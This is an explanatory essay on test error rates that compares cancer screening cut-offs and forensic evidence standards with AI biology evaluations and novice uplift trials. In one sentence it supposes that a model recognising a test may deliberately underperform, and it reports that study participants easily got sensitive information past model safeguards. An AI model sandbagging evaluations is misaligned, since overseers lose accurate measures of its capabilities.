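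Another error, verification bias, occurs when researchers check mainly the positive results. Suppose 100 people in a study have cancer and the test flags 60 of them. Doctors examine everyone it flags but nobody it clears, and 15 of the 40 missed patients later return with symptoms. The researchers know of 75 cancers, so they calculate a sensitivity of 80% instead of the true 60%. A regulator that investigated only flagged AI models would overestimate its test's sensitivity for the same reason.

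The cancer registry reduced this problem for Galleri because it also recorded diagnoses among people with negative results. But it couldn't record cancers that went undetected for more than a year, which also made some positive results look wrong. Of the 303 people with apparent false positives in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds, about six times the rate expected from the other participants. The test had probably detected some of those cancers before they were diagnosed.

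Screening distorts survival figures because of lead time, which is how much earlier screening detects a disease than symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Suppose a man's symptoms lead to a cancer diagnosis at 70 and he dies at 73. If screening finds the cancer at 65 and he still dies at 73, his survival after diagnosis rises from three years to eight. He now counts as a five-year survivor, even though he hasn't lived any longer.

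Overdiagnosis raises survival rates too. If 50 of 100 cancer patients survive for five years, the survival rate is 50%. If screening also finds harmless cancers in another 100 people, all of whom survive, the rate rises to 75%, although the same 50 people have died. Trials therefore count deaths among everyone invited, including those never diagnosed. Even the share of cancers found late can mislead. In NHS-Galleri, the tested group had slightly more stage III and IV cancers than the untested group, but they made up a smaller share of its staged cases (52% versus 55%).

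### One bowel test with several cut-offs

Bowel screening programmes in Britain and the Netherlands test stool samples for blood, measured in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. They offer anyone whose result is above the cut-off a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove growths called polyps before they turn into cancer.

| Programme or use | Cut-off (micrograms per gram) |
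|---|---|
| England | 120, falling to 80 by March 2028 |
| Northern Ireland | 120 |
| Scotland and Wales | 80 |
| Netherlands | 47 |
| British patients with symptoms | 10 |

A reading of 50 therefore leads to a colonoscopy in the Netherlands but to no follow-up in any of the British screening programmes. The same reading would justify an urgent cancer referral if the patient had gone to a British family doctor with symptoms, as RCGP Learning explains. People with symptoms are more likely to have cancer, so weaker evidence is enough to justify further tests.

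The differences between the screening programmes have more to do with the supply of colonoscopies. Kuipers (2015) gives a simple rule for a new programme:

$$\text{acceptable positive rate} = \frac{\text{colonoscopies available per year}}{\text{eligible people} \times \text{share taking part} \div \text{years between tests}}$$

Suppose a country has 4 million eligible people, 70% of them are screened every two years, and its hospitals can provide 70,000 colonoscopies a year. It tests 1.4 million people a year and can follow up at most 5% of them, so it has to set the cut-off at a level that no more than 5% will exceed. An AI regulator with too few experts to investigate every flagged model would face the same constraint.

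The Netherlands learned this in 2014, when it started with a cut-off of 15. Pilot studies had suggested that 60% of people would take part and 6.4% of them would test positive. *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) reports that 71% took part and, after adjustment for age, 10.6% of them tested positive. The pilots had used a different manufacturer's test. The number of colonoscopies needed for the year rose from 28,000 to 64,000, according to Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar (2014), and waiting times grew.

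The programme couldn't promptly investigate everyone who tested positive, so it accepted more false negatives and raised the cut-off to 47 halfway through the year. It could make the change mid-year because the organisers were watching the results week by week. For every 1,000 people tested, referrals fell from 106 to 67, cancers found from 5.8 to 4.4, and advanced adenomas found, a dangerous kind of polyp, from about 31 to 21. The next round of screening caught many of the missed growths, but not all.

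The positive predictive value has since fallen without a change in the cut-off. In late 2014, 49% of people who had a colonoscopy after a positive test had cancer or an advanced adenoma. By 2024, 31% had either of these or another kind of advanced polyp, according to RIVM's *Factsheet 2025 Bevolkingsonderzoek Darmkanker* (2026). The base rate was probably lower by then because earlier rounds had removed many growths and the programme had expanded to younger people.

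Only about 4% of the colonoscopies in 2024 found cancer, far below Galleri's 52%, but the case for bowel screening is much stronger. Randomised trials of an older stool test found that screening reduced bowel cancer deaths by roughly 15%, and a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. Colonoscopy is also fairly safe. RIVM counted 83 serious complications and two deaths among nearly 58,000 Dutch colonoscopies in 2024, while the programme prevented an estimated 1,380 deaths.

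England set its bowel screening cut-off at 120 in 2019, largely because it had too few colonoscopies for a lower one. The UK National Screening Committee had recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, but the change to 80 began only in 2026 and will take until 2028 so that screening centres can recruit staff. The committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) cites University of Sheffield modelling that predicts 36% more positive results and 663 more cancers found each year at first, and 867 fewer bowel cancer deaths a year after 25 years. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) also gives expected savings of £32 million a year, so neither accuracy nor long-run cost explains the delay.

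The Netherlands may have reason to raise its cut-off. Homan, van Wifferen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimalisatie van het Nederlandse Bevolkingsonderzoek naar Darmkanker*, simulated 6,884 possible programmes. When they allowed ages, cut-off and frequency to change together, the most cost-effective option was to keep the cut-off at 47 and test everyone aged 50 to 75 every year, but this would require 57% more colonoscopies. If the country can't provide that many, the researchers recommend testing people aged 50 to 80 every two years and raising the cut-off to 80, the level England is lowering its own to.

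## What error rates must a forensic method show in court?

American courts have never set a maximum error rate for forensic methods such as comparing fingerprints or bullets, even though a false match can send an innocent person to prison. Unlike a health service, which can follow up a false alarm with a better test, a criminal court often has no better test to check a match. Judges decide method by method whether a jury may hear the evidence, and the error rate is only one of the things they consider.

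### The judge as gatekeeper

For most of the twentieth century, courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court refused to admit an early lie-detector test. Under *Frye*, a method had to be generally accepted in its field. Some states still use this rule. Its weakness is that the field may consist mostly of people who practise the method and believe in it.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, list the five *Daubert* factors:

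- whether researchers can test the method
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it

None of the factors has a minimum threshold, and a judge can admit a method with an unknown error rate if it does well on the other factors.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. "Reliable" here means trustworthy, so it covers validity as well as consistency. Since 2023, the rule has stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. The Supreme Court had already set that standard, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which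 drafts the rules, explains that many courts were leaving the conditions for the jury to weigh. A judge who doubts a method's studies should now exclude the testimony rather than rely on cross-examination to expose the problem.

### Two kinds of validity

DNA testing showed how badly this gatekeeping had worked. By 2016, the tests had cleared 342 convicted people, many of whom had gone to prison partly because of faulty forensic testimony. President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what scientists could do about the problem. PCAST responded with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which covers methods that compare a crime-scene sample with one from a suspect to judge whether they share a source.

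The council distinguished two kinds of validity that courts had often confused. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it properly and did so in the case at hand. These correspond to Rule 702's requirements that methods be reliable and that they be reliably applied.

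A valid method can still be applied badly. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Fingerprint comparison is a valid method, but an international committee found that confirmation bias contributed to the mistake. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way if the testers used a broken script or made little effort to draw out what the model could do.

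Most comparisons of fingerprints and bullets depend on an examiner's judgment, not on fixed steps that researchers can check one by one. PCAST therefore demanded at least two properly designed black-box studies of each method. In these studies, many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes. In PCAST's view, experience, training and professional certificates could not replace such studies because they don't show how often examiners are wrong.

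PCAST also wanted courts to hear the upper end of the error rate's 95% confidence interval, because a small study can easily miss rare errors. If a study of *n* samples finds no errors, the upper bound is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

or roughly 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large. With 100 samples and no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. An AI evaluation that wrongly flagged none of 20 harmless models could have a false-positive rate of 14%.

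In a statistical appendix, the council added that a method's false-positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower depending on its use. This is the closest thing in the debate to a numerical standard. Even a method that produced no false positives would have to be tested on 59 samples to bring the upper bound on its rate below 5%. The imaginary AI evaluation in the first section would fail this standard because it flags 10% of harmless models.

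PCAST's verdicts, which it reviewed in an addendum the next year, varied widely.

| Method | Evidence of foundational validity |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Clear |
| Fingerprints | Clear |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Only for up to three people, with the suspect contributing at least 20% |
| Firearms | One properly designed study, which was not enough |
| Bite marks, shoeprints and hair | None |

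The limit on DNA mixtures mattered in a New York murder case, where two competing computer programs gave conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, around 1% of the total. The judge excluded the evidence because nobody had tested the software enough. According to PCAST (2017), the developer of one program argued that such testing was unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible to implicate an innocent person. The council was unpersuaded because the calculation's assumptions about DNA profiles could be wrong. As in the *Albemarle* hiring case, a validation study supports a method only for the kinds of case it covered.

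### What the fingerprint studies found

Fingerprint examiners testified in court for most of a century before anyone measured their accuracy on a large scale. Bradford Ulery and colleagues did so for the FBI in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair contained a latent print (the kind of partial mark people leave at a crime scene) and a clean print from a known finger. The results below are for latent prints that examiners considered good enough to support an identification.

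| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 | 6 |
| Exclusion | 450 | 3,622 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

The false-positive rate was 0.1% and the false-negative rate was 7.5%. Examiners were evidently much more careful to avoid a false match than a missed one, which is consistent with the harm of convicting an innocent person. An identification had a likelihood ratio of roughly 400, compared with 69 for a positive result on the Galleri cancer test. Five examiners made the six false identifications, and a second examiner checking the same pairs would have caught all six.

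PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and calculated an upper bound of 1 false positive in 306. It also reported an upper bound of 1 in 18 from a smaller study by the Miami-Dade police. The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that most of their 42 false positives were clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger. But clerical errors happen in real laboratories too, and a false match harms a defendant whatever caused it. A court that wants a single error rate for fingerprint comparison has to choose between upper bounds that differ by a factor of 17.

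Police now find many suspects by searching databases of millions of people's fingerprints. The computer picks out the prints most similar to the one from the scene, so the wrong candidates look unusually convincing. Austin Hicklin and colleagues studied this problem in *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches of an automated fingerprint identification system* (2025), using 14,224 answers from 156 examiners. Examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, and false exclusions in 4.2% of comparisons between prints from the same person. These percentages count every answer, including those where the examiner judged the print unusable, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2011 figures. Still, the database searches didn't cause the surge in false matches that some had feared.

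The examiners in these studies volunteered and knew they were taking a test. They may have been more careful than usual, and weaker examiners may not have volunteered.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare the fine marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. PCAST found only one properly designed study, from the Ames Laboratory in 2014. The researchers gave 218 examiners cartridge cases fired from pistols of the same model. In the 2,178 comparisons where the cases came from different guns, examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and answered "inconclusive" in 735.

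The false-positive rate depends on what one does with those 735 answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors | Answers counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 | 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Wrong | 757 | 2,178 | 34.8% |

Counting inconclusive answers as correct makes a low error rate too easy to achieve, since an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero. But counting them as wrong penalizes examiners for admitting that a worn or damaged sample contains too little information. PCAST left them out, which makes sense if the question is how far a jury should trust an examiner who reaches a conclusion. Without them, the upper bound on the error rate was 2.2%, or 1 in 46.

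If inconclusive answers are left out of the error rate, examiners can lower their rate by declining the hard cases. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that "inconclusive" can also be a mistake when the marks contain enough information for a decision.

Examiners in the Ames study also answered "inconclusive" for 34% of pairs from different guns but only 1% of pairs from the same gun, so an inconclusive answer in that study was strong evidence that the pair came from different guns. The rate for different guns may be high partly because some laboratories forbid examiners to rule out a gun of the right make and model on the fine marks alone. A jury that didn't know these rates would probably treat "inconclusive" as no evidence either way, which is unfair to the defendant.

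*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Keith Monson, Erich Smith and Eugene Peters, 2023), a larger study, found the same pattern. In it, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, with estimated false-positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. But about two thirds of the answers on bullets from different guns were inconclusive. Excluding those answers raises the rate for bullets to about 2%, and counting them as errors raises it to about 66%.

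The same team later sent examiners some of the same samples again without telling them. When the samples came from different guns, examiners repeated their earlier answer only about 65% of the time, and a second examiner agreed with the first about 37% of the time. Most of the disagreements were between a definite answer and an inconclusive one. A single error rate doesn't show this inconsistency, so researchers should publish the full table of answers.

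Older firearms studies reported much lower error rates because of their design. In a closed-set study, the gun that fired each bullet is always among the candidates, so an examiner can pick the closest match or work by elimination. In real cases, the police may not have found the right gun. PCAST found that closed-set studies had underestimated false-positive and inconclusive rates by more than a factor of 100.

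AI evaluations also produce inconclusive results, for example when a model refuses to attempt a task or testers can't rule out a dangerous ability. A rule that attaches consequences to a score has to specify how these results count, because if an inconclusive result counts as a pass, a developer benefits from running a weak test.

### The method that failed

Forensic dentists claimed they could match a bite on a victim's skin to a suspect's teeth. Such a match requires that front teeth differ enough to tell people apart and that skin records those differences accurately. Courts admitted this evidence for decades without good studies of either assumption.

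In the few bitemark studies that existed, PCAST found false-positive rates typically above 10% and sometimes far higher, even though several of the studies used the easier closed-set design. Examiners also struggled to decide whether an injury was a human bite at all, which they must do before making any comparison. When 38 experienced examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries, they agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the mark was a bite.

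Keith Harward spent 33 years in prison in Virginia after forensic dentists linked his teeth to bite marks on a rape victim. DNA testing cleared him in 2016. The dentists had training and certificates, and their colleagues generally accepted the method, so it could appear to satisfy *Frye*. The expense of a black-box study would have been small compared with the harm of one wrongful conviction. PCAST thought the method so unpromising that it advised against spending much money to improve it.

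### The objections to PCAST

The Justice Department rejected the report almost at once. Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, says that Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt its recommendations and that the FBI called the report's criteria "subjectively derived". Justice Department officials had already complained that the council had no forensic scientists on it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). But the council had consulted forensic scientists, including some at the FBI's own laboratory, and measuring an error rate takes more skill in statistics than in comparing bullets.

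Critics made the more serious charge that PCAST had overlooked published studies that met its criteria. PCAST asked them to name the studies and received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers. It had already reviewed most of these, and none filled the gaps it had identified. In December 2016 the Justice Department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

In the proceedings of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2018), critics applied the *Daubert* factors to the report itself, objecting that it had not been peer reviewed and was not generally accepted. The objection about peer review is fair, but the report is an interpretation of other people's studies, and anyone can check that interpretation against them. Judicature's *Up to the Courts* lists reviews from 2009 and 2017 that also found that many widely used forensic methods fell short of normal scientific standards.

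Some fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when they have no clinical trials. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while an expert witness may help send someone to prison. An AI regulator that blocks a product is closer to the expert witness, since the developer hasn't consented and doesn't benefit.

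The Justice Department objected again in 2021, arguing more persuasively that error rates vary between laboratories and examiners, so no single study can supply a rate for every case. The Ames study supports this, because 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. The average rate of 1% was too high for most examiners and far too low for a few. This variation is a reason to test each examiner as well as the method, as PCAST's second kind of validity requires, but it doesn't justify giving the jury no error rate.

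Prosecutors also worried that losing a method would let guilty people go free. That harm is real, and how much weight it deserves depends on how one compares it with convicting innocent people. PCAST limited its standard to evidence in court, where the consequences of a mistake are worse, and did not ask the police to stop using weak methods to generate leads.

### Admitting the test but limiting the claim

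Most judges kept admitting fingerprint and firearms evidence after 2016, but many restricted what the expert could tell the jury. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, D.C., allowed a firearms examiner to testify only that the defendant's gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland held, by four votes to three, that an examiner could testify that the marks on bullets were consistent with a particular gun, but not that the gun had fired them. The same year, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, excluded such evidence altogether.

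The Justice Department's rules for testimony now forbid examiners to claim absolute certainty or a zero error rate. The need for such rules was clear from a review of old cases involving FBI hair examiners. In their first results, the department and the FBI reported scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases in which an examiner had given evidence against the defendant at trial.

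Limiting what an expert may claim is a sensible compromise when a test has some value but its error rate is uncertain, because the jury can still use the evidence and the expert can't exaggerate it. But it works only if the milder wording changes what jurors do. Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier tested this in 2020 by showing mock jurors different versions of a firearms expert's testimony. Most of the milder versions made little difference to verdicts, but jurors convicted less often when the expert said only that the gun could not be excluded.

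An AI regulator could likewise accept a virology score as proof of a model's knowledge but not of uplift. An automatic trigger, however, has no jury to weigh that limited claim, because the rule either holds the model back or doesn't. A regulator with doubts about the score would have to choose a weaker action for the rule to trigger, such as further tests.

### Machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, including those who rely on AI tools, but it doesn't clearly apply when a witness with no expertise reports a machine's output. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

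Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such evidence to the standards of Rule 702, but it is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and commenters disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to explain it. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to advance it. The new version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,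 Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project.

The redraft is still a useful model because it deals with systems that nobody can fully explain. It would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. If nobody can explain the system, the court should usually keep the evidence out, but the party offering it could make up for the missing explanation with validation studies showing a low error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would have judges ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had tested it. Like *Daubert*, the draft sets no maximum error rate.

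If the government went to trial in federal court to block an AI model, it would normally present its test results through an expert, so the existing Rule 702 would apply. Its lawyers would have to persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the evaluation was a reliable method and the testers had applied it reliably to that model. The developer's lawyers would presumably ask for the error rate.

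## Do biology evaluations predict what people can do in a laboratory?

Nobody can yet state the error rate of a biology evaluation, but researchers have tested whether evaluations predict what people can do more directly in biology than in other areas of frontier risk. Models that beat experts on written questions gave novices a large advantage on similar questions, but no clear advantage in a laboratory. The laboratory trial was too small to show that the benchmarks are useless. Anthropic and OpenAI made important decisions before the trial ended.

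### Questions that models answer better than experts

Most biology evaluations are sets of written questions. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and none of the false ones. Human experts score about 22%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

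Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have since outscored the experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. They scored between 48% and 61%, compared with the experts' reference score of 31%.

A trigger set at the expert score would therefore flag all 13 models, giving the test a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it wouldn't change the odds that a model is dangerous. A regulator could raise the threshold, but it would need evidence of what a higher score means in practice, which a comparison with experts doesn't provide.

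Some newer evaluations test whether models can carry out tasks, not just answer questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents use software tools to complete multi-step biology tasks, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. *ABC-Bench* also reports one physical test, in which a model wrote a procedure and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot. This is direct evidence of a link between score and capability. But one success can't establish an error rate, and the test didn't involve a novice, whose abilities are the usual concern.

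Benchmarks may also have weak content validity. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity that scientists face every day. It introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data instead.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could use the information in AI models. They gave problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI models and working with the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did longer computing tasks under only one of these conditions.

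Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so a model's benchmark score overstated what these users could achieve with it. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

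The study has some ordinary weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found benchmark questions posted online. Its main limitation as evidence of predictive validity is that it measured success with the same benchmarks whose value is in doubt. An emergency call centre couldn't validate its written hiring test by showing that applicants score higher with a crib sheet. The study shows that novices can get good answers from a model, but not that they can do the laboratory work.

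### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that measured performance in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

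Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but otherwise had to work everything out for themselves over 39 four-hour sessions. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' capabilities than how often they refused requests. Scientists who didn't know which group each participant was in judged the results.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model the work of making a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus.

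| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

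Some of these models had outscored most virologists on the benchmarks, but this result is only weak evidence against the benchmarks. The interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the 5% significance level.

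The trial does put a rough limit on how much the models helped. Its upper bound of 2.62 is just below 2.63, the lower bound in the computer study. The two results are consistent, because answering questions more accurately is different from finishing a laboratory project. But a regulator who inferred a fourfold gain in the laboratory from a fourfold gain at the computer would probably have been wrong about these novices.

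The results for individual steps were more favourable to the models. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is more a reason to run a larger trial than a finding.

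### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two fifths of those with access never sent a model an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped the model find the problem.

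The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes how researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations. One core task began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the participants with models as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones.

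The notebooks showed that only 29 of the participants ended up using components and a method that could have worked. Twelve participants completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. This assumes that the people who chose the wrong components or method would have done the hands-on part about as well as those who chose correctly, which nobody can check.

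Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. The reanalysis also suggests that the 2025 benchmarks did not test something the work required, because models with expert-level scores often failed at a step that required no laboratory skill.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak doubt that tacit knowledge offers much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their view deserves some weight because they have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. But the trial's low completion rates show that many novices find even basic work hard when they have only eight weeks to learn it.

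The trial also tested only novices. A biology graduate is more likely to notice when a model is wrong and to ask useful follow-up questions, so high benchmark scores might predict uplift for trained people even if they don't for beginners. The trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to obtain. But a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks on the work and ask other people for help, neither of which the trial allowed.

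Researchers could learn little about predictive validity from this trial alone, even if it were much larger, because they need to know whether models with higher scores give people more uplift. Active Site let participants use all the models together, so the trial produced one estimate of uplift for one generation of models. Researchers would need many such estimates to measure the correlation between scores and uplift.

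One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies rely on between trials. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since one leading biology benchmark cost even more, at $2.9 million. At two trials a year, collecting ten results would take about five years, and by then the first few would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

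### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's main outcome before they knew the results. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
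|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, 17 people are too few to prove much about virologists in general.

The forecasters were more clearly wrong about how many people would succeed than about how much the models would help. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%, but not the forecast 27%. The overall median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval, whose upper limit is 2.62.

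Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Such a small change is reasonable after a trial with only nine successes.

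The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question are more useful to a regulator. If a future trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the expected risk, because many other things have to go wrong before there is an outbreak. These forecasts are judgments about the link from use to harm, which no laboratory trial can measure.

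After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of people with access to models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They were predicting slow growth, but Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Evidence on newer models

The public evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from written exercises in which people plan a biological project and experts grade the plans. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compiles Anthropic's results alongside approximate VCT scores.

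| Model | Released | VCT score | Result of uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35% | 1.82 times the score without the model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |

This is about as close as the public record comes to a validation study of a biology benchmark, because each model has both a benchmark score and a separate measure of uplift. But it covers only three models, and the third doesn't fit the pattern. The drop for Opus 4.6 may not reflect a loss of ability, since a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform.

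Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as its warning level, and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The trials were small and their ratios were reported without confidence intervals, so the difference of 0.03 could easily be noise. A rule that treated 1.97 as safe and 2.00 as dangerous would therefore be arbitrary.

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biology evaluation that could support a common threshold across companies. They wanted one that leaves current models room to score higher, that other organisations have accepted, and that covers every stage from the first idea to an attack. None of the evaluations they examined met all three conditions.

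### "We can't rule it out"

In May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, if a model had reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on key evaluations, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger standard. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." Kaplan worried that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could.

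This kind of trigger takes effect unless tests show that a model is safe, whereas an ordinary trigger takes effect only if they show danger. Its quality depends mainly on avoiding false negatives, because a model wrongly cleared as safe gets weaker protection. False positives matter less. Added security costs money and some honest biologists will be wrongly refused, but people can still use the model, and Anthropic could relax the safeguards if later tests showed that they were unnecessary. Because these consequences are mild, acting on weak evidence is defensible.

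OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability while saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues. It treated GPT-5.5 the same way in April 2026.

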